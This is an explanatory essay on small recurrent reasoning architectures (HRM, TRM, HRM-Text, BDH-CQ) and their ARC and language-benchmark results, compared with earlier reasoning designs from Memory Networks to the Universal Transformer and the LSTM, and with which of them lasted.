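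Without the averaging, STRM solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only 55% of the test puzzles. Averaging at a single shared rate raised the test score to 81.9%, and using a spread of fast and slow rates added another nine points. HRM's idea of two speeds therefore survives in STRM in a modest form. It seems to prevent the network from memorising its 1,000 training puzzles, and it doesn't require any part of the network to act as a planner.

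The same paper corrected an error in the maze data. A maze can have several shortest paths, and TRM's software rotated the original path along with the maze, which broke the test set's rule for choosing among them. With corrected paths, TRM's score rose from the published 85.3% to 94.5% at its best checkpoint. The architecture contributed nothing to this gain, which is nearly as large as TRM's original improvement over HRM on mazes.

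Rival designs also did worse when tested under the same conditions. Glass and colleagues retrained three of them on the standard 1,000 Sudokus, using the original code. Their scores fell from the published 94.2% to 71.1%, from 96.6% to 73.6% and from 97.5% to 20.5%. A ranking based on the published scores would therefore have been badly wrong, but the drops don't show that anyone reported a false result, because the published scores had relied on more training data or much more computation.

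Making these models larger or more general has been harder than simplifying them. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding layers or widening them. They also trained one 27-million-parameter network on arithmetic, Sudoku, mazes and the Game of Life together. It solved 28% of the arithmetic problems, almost none of the Game of Life problems, and no Sudokus or mazes. They stopped that run after 300 of 2,000 planned rounds of training, so it is only weak evidence that one network can't solve all four. Glass and colleagues had more success training STRM on six closely related types of pencil puzzle together, all on 10-by-10 grids. At its best, it solved 84.7% of the test puzzles.

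### From puzzles to language

Sapient addressed the question of generality in May 2026, when Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a billion-parameter language model using HRM's two-speed design. For each token, the model runs two cycles, each with three fast updates and one slow update. To keep training stable, it rescales its state after every module and traces errors back through two steps at first and five later. Training took 46 hours on 16 graphics processors and cost about $1,472.

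HRM-Text also trains only on pairs of questions and answers, and the training penalty counts only errors in the answers, whereas most language models learn to predict every token of their training text. Its attention mask, which controls which tokens can draw on which others, lets all the tokens of a question draw on one another. The usual mask lets each token draw only on earlier ones.

To separate these changes, Wang and colleagues trained models with each combination at equal training compute. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, and GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems. Scores are in per cent:

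| Architecture (1 billion parameters) | Training objective | Attention mask | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | All tokens | Usual | 40.55 | 48.37 |
| Transformer | Answers only | Usual | 47.72 | 69.75 |
| Transformer | Answers only | Questions fully visible | 53.15 | 75.06 |
| HRM | All tokens | Usual | 43.68 | 66.19 |
| HRM | Answers only | Usual | 50.60 | 79.91 |
| HRM | Answers only | Questions fully visible | 60.73 | 84.53 |

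The MMLU score rises by about 20 points from the first row to the last. The new objective and mask account for 12.6 points, and switching to the HRM architecture adds 7.6. On GSM8K, the objective and mask account for 26.7 of 36 points and the architecture for 9.5. The split depends on the order of the changes. If the architecture changes first, it adds only 3.1 points on MMLU but 17.8 on GSM8K. The architecture helps in either order, which is a better result than HRM's hierarchy achieved on puzzles.

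The 1-billion-parameter transformer may be too weak a baseline. To match HRM-Text's compute, it had to train on about 170 billion tokens, compared with HRM-Text's 60 billion. The HRM-Text training set has only 40 billion unique tokens, so the transformer probably trained on much of the data several times. A 3-billion-parameter transformer can use the same compute to train on 60 billion tokens. Of two such models, the one that did better on MMLU scored 56.67%, which cuts HRM-Text's lead on that benchmark from 7.6 points to about 4. The same model scored 75.66% on GSM8K, where HRM-Text still led by almost 9 points.

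Other recurrent designs came close to HRM. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, HRM scored 82.2%, the looped design RINS 79.9%, and a deep 3-billion-parameter transformer 77.0%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recurrence in general. One comparison favours HRM's separate fast and slow modules. At 0.6 billion parameters, a TRM-style model with one shared module needed twice as much training compute to get about the same scores. At a billion parameters, the shared version became unstable, although it also had fewer recursions at that size.

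All these measurements come from Sapient and its co-authors at MIT, who have released the code. They also make the larger claim that HRM-Text competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with 96 to 432 times less training compute. That comparison is much weaker evidence about architecture than the ablation, because the other models learned mostly from raw text, while HRM-Text learned from material in the benchmarks' question-and-answer form. Several of its data sources are also synthetic. Larger models presumably generated them, and the training compute total doesn't include that work.

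The paper's comparison includes two looped language models from other groups, Huginn and Ouro. Compute is in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Training compute | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | Recurrent | 1 billion | 1 | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Huginn | Recurrent | 3.5 billion | 127 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 12.6 |
| Ouro | Recurrent | 1.4 billion | 259 | 67.4 | 78.9 | 22.4 |
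| Olmo 3 | Ordinary transformer | 7 billion | 252 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 40.0 |

Ouro and Olmo 3 used almost the same compute, but Ouro has a fifth of the parameters. Ouro scores slightly higher on MMLU and GSM8K but far lower on MATH, a set of competition problems. The two models had different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence. Ouro's results do show that a looped language model can train on 7 trillion tokens and compete with a larger ordinary one on some tasks. HRM-Text has not been trained at anywhere near that scale, and Wang and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

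Recurrence reduces the number of parameters a model needs, but it doesn't save computation when the model runs. HRM-Text does about four times as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. For a company that serves a model to millions of users, this extra computation could cancel out much of the saving in training.

### Learning from examples without retraining

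Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tackled the need to retrain for every new task. Pathway, the company behind this 150-million-parameter model, published the paper in August 2026. BDH-CQ reads a task's demonstrations one after another and stores what it learns in a recurrent memory:

new memory = U(old memory, demonstration)

BDH-CQ then works on the test grid by repeatedly updating a second state, much as TRM does, with the memory as an input. Its parameters don't change, and it needs no puzzle identifiers. To fill a grid with the colour of its one coloured cell, it would have to infer the rule at test time from the grids of 1s, 4s and 6s, whereas HRM and TRM would have trained on those grids.

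BDH-CQ scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks with two attempts. That is lower than HRM or TRM scored, but BDH-CQ attempted a harder version of the problem. The model is very cheap to run, though the paper gives two different costs for the same score. The first is $0.0007 per task, based on 0.85 seconds of processor time. A later section gives $0.00265, nearly four times as much.

The outside evidence is limited. Researchers at Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the 29.5% without access to the model's parameters, but they co-wrote the paper. They used the public tasks, and HRM's score fell by about 9 points when ARC Prize tested it on hidden tasks instead. BDH-CQ's 60% on ConceptARC is weak evidence of how it would do on new tasks, because its training data included that collection.

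The more informative tests used puzzles that the team generated after training had finished. BDH-CQ learned new colour substitutions and got all 96 grids right. After demonstrations with two to four bars, it sorted up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only one grid out of 24 right. In a follow-up, adding a single eight-bar demonstration raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model can evidently learn a rule from examples, but it often fails to sort many more bars than the examples showed.

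None of this can show what the architecture contributes. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret, and the paper doesn't compare the model with a matched transformer trained on the same data, which included several large collections of generated ARC-style puzzles. The paper mentions that in early experiments the design scales like a transformer from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but it gives no measurements.

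### General models and the cost of a puzzle

In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues called the year's main theme the "refinement loop", which repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. By their definition, TRM's training is one example. Others include language models that write programs, test them on the demonstrations and revise them, and commercial models that check their own reasoning. TRM won the contest's $50,000 first prize for papers, but the top score, 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, went to a system that trained further on each task at test time and relied heavily on synthetic data.

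A refinement loop can also run entirely outside a model. The company Poetiq wrote software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. The model's ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 31% to 54% without a new architecture, but the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

By December 2026, these scores were far out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four contest teams scored above 85% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks using open-source systems that run offline, and that the winner scored 91.25%. The best published score in the HRM family is URM's 16.0%, on public tasks.

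Small models might still be worth having if they were cheaper. The costs that Engdahl and colleagues and Chollet and colleagues report show that this is true of only some of them:

| System | Benchmark | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | ARC-AGI-1 | 29.5% | $0.0007 to $0.0027 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI-1 | 32% | $1.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | ARC-AGI-1 | 34.2% | $0.040 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | $1.76 |
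| Winner of the 2025 contest | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

TRM cost 44 times as much per task as GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model with a slightly lower score, because TRM's cost includes training. Jolicoeur-Martineau used four H100 processors for about three days, which at $2 per processor-hour comes to roughly $576, or $1.44 for each of the 400 evaluation tasks. BDH-CQ avoids this expense. Luna cost 57 times as much as BDH-CQ, using the lower of BDH-CQ's two cost figures. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduced the ratio to about 11, or 3 using the higher figure.

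The clearest advantages of HRM and TRM are therefore their small size and how little data they need. TRM's Sudoku model trained in less than 36 hours on one graphics processor, so a university group could do this kind of research. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that a language model could call on such networks as tools for narrow problems. They could then be useful without changing how anyone builds the language model.

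The newest ARC benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, suits the small models even less. It places a system in a game with no stated rules or goal, so a network like TRM has no solved grids to train on. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once leading models understand a game, they generally need about as many actions as people do. Faisal reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%, though with a special test setup.

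### Has the design reached the leading models?

Huginn, Ouro and HRM-Text show that repeated layers can work in language models, but the largest has 3.5 billion parameters, and none is a leading general model. None of the studies above reports that a leading model uses such recurrence. Developers of the strongest commercial models publish little about their architectures, so one of those models could use it without outsiders knowing.

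The family is also young. HRM is 18 months old, and HRM-Text, the strongest evidence that the design helps outside puzzles, is seven months old. Whether the design will be a lasting advance is still undecided. Adoption would be considerably more likely if a group other than Sapient measured a compute-matched gain in a much larger language model.

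## Which earlier successes on reasoning benchmarks faded?

It is too early to judge whether HRM and its successors will last, so this section covers six designs that did well on reasoning benchmarks between 2014 and 2020. None became standard in leading systems, though one partly lasted.

| Design | Benchmark | Score | Main comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end Memory Network (2015) | bAbI, 1,000 examples per task | 87.6% | Memory Network without hints, 59.8% | Partly lasted |
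| Differentiable Neural Computer (2016) | bAbI, 10,000 examples per task | 96.2% | Memory Network, 92.5% | Faded |
| Relation Network (2017) | CLEVR | 95.5% | Stacked attention, 76.6% | Faded |
| Wild Relation Network (2018) | Matrix puzzles | 62.6% | Adapted image network, 48.0% | Faded |
| SCAN architectures (2019) | SCAN, new verb | 98.8% | Ordinary recurrent network, 1.2% | Faded |
| Universal Transformer (2018) | bAbI, 10,000 examples per task | 99.7% | Ordinary transformer, 77.9% | Faded |

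A mechanism counts as "partly lasted" here only if it survives in another design that is widely used, since almost any idea survives in some research prototype. The list can't show how often the kind of architecture listed here fails, because most of these cases are known for having disappointed.

### Memory Networks

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the bAbI tasks, 20 types of question about very short stories. Most of the stories come from a simple simulation in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. For instance, a model may have to combine "John picked up the football" with "John is in the playground" to say where the football is.

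The Memory Network, which Weston and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2014, stores each sentence of the story separately and looks up the relevant ones. An extended version answered 93% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% for the original and 49% for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent network of the time. The comparison favoured the Memory Networks because their training data, unlike the LSTM's, marked which sentences contained the evidence for each answer.

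Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for these hints. Their model turns each sentence into two vectors (lists of numbers), one for finding the sentence and one for reading its content. These are now usually called the key and the value. The model then compares the question with every key:

weight of sentence i = softmax(question · key i)

result = sum of (weight i × value i)

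new question = question + result

The softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model then uses a weighted mixture of the sentences instead of choosing a single one, which is called soft attention. Because a small change in the weights produces a small change in the answer, ordinary training can adjust them. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call the three steps a hop, and repeating them lets the model follow a chain of facts.

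In one example, John takes the milk and later moves to the hallway, while Sandra and Mary walk elsewhere. The model is asked where the milk is. In the first hop, it puts 88% of its weight on the sentence about John taking the milk, and in the second, it puts all its weight there. In the third, it puts all its weight on the sentence about John moving to the hallway, which gives the right answer.

With 1,000 training examples per task, the best version got 12.4% of the questions wrong according to the paper's table, or 12.6% according to its text. The LSTM got 51.3% wrong, and a Memory Network trained without hints got 40.2% wrong. In one set of runs, increasing the number of hops from one to three reduced the error rate from 25.8% to 13.3%.

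Weston and colleagues hoped that the tasks would help researchers build systems that can reason and hold a conversation. They called the tasks prerequisites, but warned that a model that solved them all might still be far from full reasoning, and they wanted successful methods to be tested on real data. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested their model on ordinary text, where it was only slightly better than tuned recurrent networks, and they doubted that soft lookups would scale well to much larger memories.

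Later work showed that bAbI was a weaker test of reasoning than it looked. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained a later Memory Network on stories paired with randomly assigned questions. It still scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. On the task that requires two facts, it scored 86%, compared with 100% when it had the right questions. On a task about the sizes of objects, a model given the questions without the real stories scored 91%, compared with 93% with both. bAbI's simulated stories use only about 150 words, so they are repetitive enough for a model to guess many answers.

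Because of these regularities, a high score was poor evidence of the ability named in the task's title. The Memory Network's advantage over the LSTM could still have been real, since an LSTM could have exploited the same regularities. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) still used the benchmark, while noting that its small vocabulary may limit generalisation.

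Of the six, Memory Networks have the best case for partial survival. Like a Memory Network, a transformer layer compares a query with a set of keys, applies a softmax, adds up the weighted values and adds the result to its input. Stacked transformer layers therefore act roughly like a Memory Network's hops. Chaudhari and Mithal (2019), in *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models*, treat the end-to-end Memory Network as a generalisation of attention. *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as a stack of attention systems connected to a memory.

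There is much less evidence that the transformer got these ideas from Memory Networks. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had already used soft attention for translation in 2014, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues presented their own model as an extension of that work. Vaswani and colleagues mention end-to-end Memory Networks as background in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. So they knew of Memory Networks, but this doesn't show that the transformer would have looked different without them. The verdict "partly lasted" therefore rests on the mechanism's survival, for which Memory Networks deserve only part of the credit. A stricter coder could reasonably choose "faded", because nobody builds leading systems around a separate store of sentences with a fixed number of hops.

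### The Neural Turing Machine and the Differentiable Neural Computer

A Memory Network reads from its memory but never edits it. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, built a network that does both. Its controller, an ordinary neural network, is connected to a table of numbers that works like a computer's memory. At each step, the controller produces a set of weights over the rows of the table. It reads a weighted average of the rows, and it writes by partly erasing them and adding new content:

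new row i = old row i × (1 − weight i × erase) + weight i × add

The controller can find a row by its content, as a Memory Network does, or by its location, such as by moving to the row after the last one it used. Because every operation is soft, the network can learn from examples how to use its memory.

The best-known test of the Neural Turing Machine was copying a sequence of random binary vectors. After training on sequences of up to 20 vectors, it could copy sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. On one sequence of 120, it duplicated a single vector, which pushed everything after it back by one place. The LSTM broke down soon after length 20. One version of the Neural Turing Machine had only 17,162 parameters. The network apparently learned to write each vector to the next row of its memory, return to the start and read the rows in order, much as a programmer would.

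The network was less successful at counting. When asked to repeat a sequence a given number of times, it could go beyond the ten repetitions it was trained on, but it didn't stop at the right number.

Two years later, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) introduced its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), in the *Nature* paper *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. The DNC added a way to free memory rows that were no longer needed and a table of links that recorded the order in which rows had been written. On bAbI, the DNC's error rate was 3.8%, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier model trained on all the tasks together.

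The DNC's more impressive results were on graphs, which are networks of labelled points and connections. It was trained on random graphs and then given a description of part of the London Underground. It followed seven-step routes correctly 98.8% of the time and found a shortest four-step path 55.3% of the time. On a family tree, it identified relations such as "maternal great uncle" with 81.8% accuracy. The best LSTM from an extensive search couldn't complete even the first lesson of the easiest graph task.

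Expectations for the differentiable neural computer (DNC) were high. Graves and colleagues wanted to scale its memory from 512 rows to thousands or millions, and to develop it for understanding scenes and language. In DeepMind's announcement, *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) hoped it would be a new tool for computer science and a new metaphor for neuroscience. Scientific American described it as a step towards neural networks that can handle logic and reasoning, and Science News' *AI system learns like a human, stores info like a computer* compared its memory to a computer's RAM.

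Graves and colleagues got the DNC's 3.8% error rate by training it 20 times and choosing the best run using separate validation questions. The average over all 20 runs was 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so someone who trained a single DNC should have expected about four times the reported error rate. The paper reports both figures, but its main text and most later comparisons use the 3.8%. The Memory Network's 7.5% was also selected from several runs, since Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each model ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

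Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, investigated why the runs differed so much. Some of their DNCs learned to use the memory and did well, while others made little use of it and failed, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point. To answer bAbI questions, the DNCs found the relevant rows almost entirely by content. The links that recorded the order of writing, one of the DNC's main additions, had little effect on the answers but took up half of the computer memory used in training. A DNC also took about four times as long as an LSTM to train on each example.

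Franke and colleagues removed the links and changed the training to force the network to use its memory. The average error fell to 6.3%, and then to 3.2% when a second controller read the text backwards. On questions about CNN news articles, which use a far larger vocabulary, their best version scored 69.8%, compared with 77.9% for the best specialised reading model.

In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) found faults in the memory of the differentiable neural computer (DNC). When the DNC freed a row, it left the old content in place, so later searches could still find it. The DNC failed completely on a copying task with more repetitions than the original one, but a version that erased freed rows and sharpened the links recording the order of writes solved it. The DNC also compared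 its search key with the whole row, including the part it was trying to retrieve. Erasing freed rows and letting the network mask that part reduced the average bAbI error from 16.9% to 9.5%.

These improvements show that the original idea had been undertested, but they came too late to matter much. The Universal Transformer had already reduced error on bAbI to 0.3% in 2018 without a writable external memory.

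The Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) counts as faded. Its lookup by content survives, but it shared this with Memory Networks and with attention for translation. Learned writing, the freeing of memory rows and the links between rows set the DNC apart, and these did not become standard in leading systems. Today's AI agents write notes to files and read them later for a similar purpose, but they do this by calling ordinary software, whereas the DNC's memory was part of the network and was trained with it.

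### Relation Networks and FiLM

The next success was on CLEVR, a benchmark that Johnson and colleagues published in 2017, which uses pictures instead of text. It has 100,000 computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions such as whether any cube has the same colour as the large metal sphere. Many of the questions require comparing objects.

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, built the comparison into the architecture. An image network first divides the picture into a grid of cells and describes each cell with a vector. The Relation Network then examines every pair of cells:

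answer = f(sum over all pairs of g(cell i, cell j, question))

The same small network g processes every pair, so it has to learn relations such as "same colour" or "to the left of" only once. An 8-by-8 grid has 64 cells and therefore 4,096 ordered pairs.

The Relation Network scored 95.5% on CLEVR, compared with 92.6% for people. The best earlier model trained on the same kind of data scored 68.5%, or 76.6% in a version improved by Santoro and colleagues. A system by Johnson and colleagues had reached 96.9%, but it also learned from step-by-step programs showing how to answer each question. The Relation Network also solved 18 of the 20 bAbI tasks.

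Santoro and colleagues argued that powerful image networks lack a general ability to answer relational questions, but gain it when a relational module is added. In their test on a simplified version of CLEVR, an ordinary image network did well on questions about single objects but scored only about 63% on questions about relations, while the Relation Network scored above 94% on both.

That claim didn't last the year. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, used an ordinary image network with no module for comparing pairs. A second network reads the question and produces two numbers for each of the image network's features, which then adjust that feature throughout the image:

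new feature = scale × old feature + shift

If the question is about metal objects, for example, the network can strengthen the features that respond to metal and suppress others. FiLM scored 97.7% on CLEVR, or 97.6% when it learned from raw pixels as the Relation Network had, roughly halving the Relation Network's error rate. The two systems differed in size and other details, so this wasn't a controlled comparison of two modules. But FiLM's result was enough to refute the claim that image networks need a relational module to answer such questions. In 2018, Hudson and Manning's MAC network reached 98.9%, which left almost no room for later designs to stand out on CLEVR.

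Relation Networks count as a faded success because their mechanism, an unweighted sum over all pairs of items, is not standard in any prominent architecture. Transformers also compare every item with every other, but they did not simply develop from Relation Networks, since the two papers appeared within about a week of each other in June 2017. In *Relational recurrent neural networks* (2018), Santoro and colleagues themselves switched to the transformer's form of attention, using it to relate stored memories to each other.

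FiLM partly lasted, if it is counted as a separate case, and there is better evidence of its influence than of Memory Networks'. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) cites FiLM when introducing the layers that adjust its image generator to the requested category, which also work by scaling and shifting features. Developers widely adopted this kind of conditioning in later image generators. That success had little to do with the visual reasoning that CLEVR was supposed to measure.

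### The Wild Relation Network and the matrix puzzles

Several of the same researchers next tried the Relation Network on matrix puzzles, a kind of intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing, and the solver chooses the missing drawing from eight options. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) generated over a million of these puzzles for *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, using known rules such as "the number of shapes increases along each row".

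The Wild Relation Network (WReN) puts each of the eight options into the grid in turn, scores the completed grid by comparing all pairs of drawings with a Relation Network, and picks the option with the highest score. WReN solved 62.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A standard image network (ResNet-50) solved 42.0%, and a ResNet version that also scored the options one at a time solved 48.0%.

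The original paper already contained reasons for caution. WReN's score dropped to 17.2% when the test puzzles used colours or sizes outside the range of the training puzzles. When Barrett and colleagues also trained WReN to identify the rule behind each puzzle, its score on the ordinary test rose by about 14 points to 76.9%. That gain, which came from changing the training signal, was as large as WReN's lead over the best image network.

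In 2019, Zhang, Gao and colleagues published a second collection, RAVEN, with 70,000 matrix puzzles. WReN scored 14.7% on it, barely above chance. An image network with an added module that used the structure of each drawing scored 59.6%, and people scored 84.4%. Within a year, newer architectures passed 90%.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, showed that this progress was largely spurious. RAVEN's software had made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct one. If the correct answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the options are then large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver can find the answer without looking at the puzzle by taking the most common value of each attribute.

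Neural networks learned to pick the answer from the options alone. CoPINet, one of the leading models, scored 91.4% when given the whole puzzle and 94.2% when Hu and colleagues trained it on only the eight options. They then built a new set of options in which no attribute value revealed the answer. The options-only version fell to 14.2%, close to chance, and the whole-puzzle version fell to 46.1%.

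The same shortcut does not explain WReN's original score. When Barrett and colleagues ran this check on their own puzzles, a network that saw only the options scored 22.4%, far below WReN's 62.6%. WReN also scores each option separately, so it can't easily count which attributes are most common among them, which may partly explain why it did so badly on RAVEN while other models did well. On the repaired puzzles it scored 23.8%, better than before but still poor. RAVEN has far fewer training puzzles than Barrett and colleagues' collection, and WReN may need more.

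WReN's first score was therefore probably genuine, but it reflected a narrow ability. The design counts as faded, and so does the Relation Network inside it, which was its best candidate for a lasting contribution.

### Architectures for the SCAN commands

The SCAN benchmark tests whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni, who introduced it in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), generated about 21,000 simple commands, which a model must translate into sequences of actions. In the best-known version of the test, the training data contains "jump" only by itself:

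| Command | Correct actions | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | Training |
| walk left twice | LTURN WALK LTURN WALK | Training |
| jump | JUMP | Training |
| jump left twice | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP | Test |

A person who understands "walk left twice" and learns what "jump" means can work out the last row immediately. To do the same, a model has to treat "left twice" as a pattern that applies to any verb. A recurrent network can instead learn each phrase with "walk" or "run" as a whole, without learning that "jump" can replace those verbs. Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network got 1.2% of the new commands right. Many researchers took this as evidence that neural networks lacked something essential to human language, and that a better architecture might supply it.

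Several designs soon did very well. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) built a network that processes word order separately from word meaning, and it averaged 91.0%. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reached 98.8% with a similar idea. Its network, which later papers call CGPS, makes two representations of each command. The first determines which input word to attend to at each step, and the second determines which action that word produces. In "jump left twice", the first can treat "jump" just like "walk", while the second only maps "jump" to JUMP.

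Early results suggested that this solution was narrow. On another SCAN test, where the correct action sequences are longer than any in training, CGPS scored about 20%, no better than Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network.

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested whether success on SCAN carried over. They used CFQ, a dataset in which a model translates English questions about films and people into database queries. The test questions use familiar words and rules in unfamiliar combinations. They also tested T5, a transformer that Google had pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. These are the scores, in per cent:

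| Model | SCAN, new verb | CFQ, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| CGPS | 98.8 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary transformer | – | 17.9 |
| Universal Transformer | – | 18.9 |
| T5, base size | 99.5 | – |
| T5, largest size (11 billion parameters) | 98.3 | 40.9 |

Furrer and colleagues tested the specialised SCAN architecture on CFQ, a second task meant to test the same ability, and it did worse than an ordinary transformer. This is unusually direct evidence against transfer. Pretraining matched the specialised architecture's score on SCAN and more than doubled the ordinary transformer's score on CFQ.

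One fair objection to the comparison with T5 is that Lake and Baroni wanted to know whether a network could learn to use a new verb from a single context, and T5's training data already included "jump" in a huge number of English sentences. T5's score doesn't show whether a network can do that, but it does address the more practical question of whether developers needed a special architecture to get the right output. T5 also failed on SCAN's longer sequences, so pretraining alone had not solved the benchmark.

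*Least-to-Most Prompting* (Zhou et al., 2022) later prompted one of OpenAI's language models to break each command into simpler ones and translate them in order. With 14 worked examples in the prompt, the model got 99.7% of the longer sequences right. Lake and Baroni's own solution, published in 2023, used a standard transformer with a new training procedure.

The SCAN architectures count as faded. The separation in CGPS resembles the transformer's separation of keys, which determine where to look, from values, which determine what to retrieve. But the transformer came first, so it can't have inherited the idea from CGPS.

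### The Universal Transformer

The last case is the closest ancestor of HRM. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the transformer's stack of different layers with recurrence. In the full version, the network also learns when to stop processing each word, so it can take more steps on an ambiguous word than on an easy one.

Dehghani and colleagues designed the Universal Transformer to combine the transformer's strength on language with recurrent networks' ability to learn step-by-step procedures. When trained on all the bAbI tasks together, it got 0.3% of the questions wrong, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary transformer. On a copying task, both models were trained on sequences of 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 400. The Universal Transformer got 91% of the symbols right, compared with 53% for the ordinary one, though it copied only about a third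 of the sequences without a mistake.

Unlike most of the other designs here, this one also did well on practical tasks from the start. It beat a comparable transformer by 0.9 points on a standard English-to-German translation test, where the ordinary transformer scored about 28. It also set a record on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage when that word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. In 2018, there were better reasons to expect lasting success from this design than from any of the other five.

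The Universal Transformer's advantage did not hold up well elsewhere. On CFQ, it led the ordinary transformer by one point in Furrer and colleagues' tests, which is within the variation between runs. In a 2021 retest on language tasks, it did worse than the ordinary transformer. The design is also awkward for developers because, like HRM-Text, it saves parameters but not computation. A network that needs many parameters to store knowledge has to make the repeated block much wider, so every repetition takes more computation.

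The influence of the Universal Transformer, published in 2018, is better documented than that of the DNC or the Relation Network. In 2019, Lan and colleagues introduced ALBERT, a compact language model that shares parameters between layers, and cited the Universal Transformer as earlier work on the technique. ALBERT was popular for a time, but it didn't make sharing standard. Looped language models have since revived the idea at a larger scale, though no developer of a leading model has reported using a looped design. The Universal Transformer therefore counts as faded. This is the verdict most likely to change, because the design will have partly lasted if a leading model adopts repeated layers.

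## Which small architecture results lasted?

The LSTM is the clearest success of this kind. It began as a small network with surprising scores on artificial puzzles and was later used for speech recognition and translation across a large part of the internet. The Neural Turing Machine and the Differentiable Neural Computer drew attention partly by beating it. State-space models, which first stood out on a test of long sequences in 2021, are a partial success.

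### How the LSTM keeps an error signal alive

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explained why training recurrent networks usually fails over long delays. Training passes an error back through the network's earlier steps, and each step multiplies the error by a connection's weight and by the slope of the unit's response. The slope of a standard unit at the time never exceeded 0.25, so a weight of 2 would at least halve the error at each step. After 20 steps, less than a millionth of it would remain. If the weight times the slope is above 1, the error can grow until learning becomes unstable.

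Their solution was a memory cell. Leaving out two functions that keep the numbers in a fixed range, it works like this:

new state = old state + input gate × new content

output = output gate × new state

The old state enters the sum with a weight of exactly 1, so an error can travel back through the cell for any number of steps without shrinking. The gates are small learned units with values between 0 and 1. The input gate lets the network store a letter, close the gate for 1,000 steps and still have the letter at the end. Without this gate, the same connection would have to both store a useful signal and keep out everything irrelevant that followed it. The output gate stops the stored letter from disturbing the rest of the network before it is needed.

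The tests were all artificial. In the adding problem, the network reads a long list of numbers, two of them marked, and must output the sum of those two. The embedded Reber grammar generates strings whose second letter must reappear as the second-to-last. A Willamette University course page, also titled *Long Short-Term Memory*, reports that the LSTM always learned this grammar, usually after about 10,000 strings, while an older method learned it only sometimes, after about 100,000. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also reported that the LSTM solved long-delay tasks that no earlier recurrent network had solved.

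Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced the LSTM, were unusually careful about what benchmarks could show. They found that many of the problems in earlier papers were so easy that choosing weights at random until the network worked was faster than using the algorithms those papers had proposed.

Whether the LSTM belongs in the reference class is debatable, because its tasks tested memory more than inference. The same is true of the Neural Turing Machine's copying task, so excluding only the LSTM would be inconsistent. The decision matters because none of the other cases examined here was a full success.

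### Fifteen years of waiting

LSTMs took years to come into wide use. In 2000, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins published the forget gate, which lets a cell clear its state and is now a standard part of the LSTM. LSTMs won handwriting-recognition contests in 2009. In 2013, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton used them to set a record on a standard speech test, and in 2014 Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used them to build a translation system. Google had moved its voice search to LSTMs by 2015 and began moving Google Translate to them in 2016.

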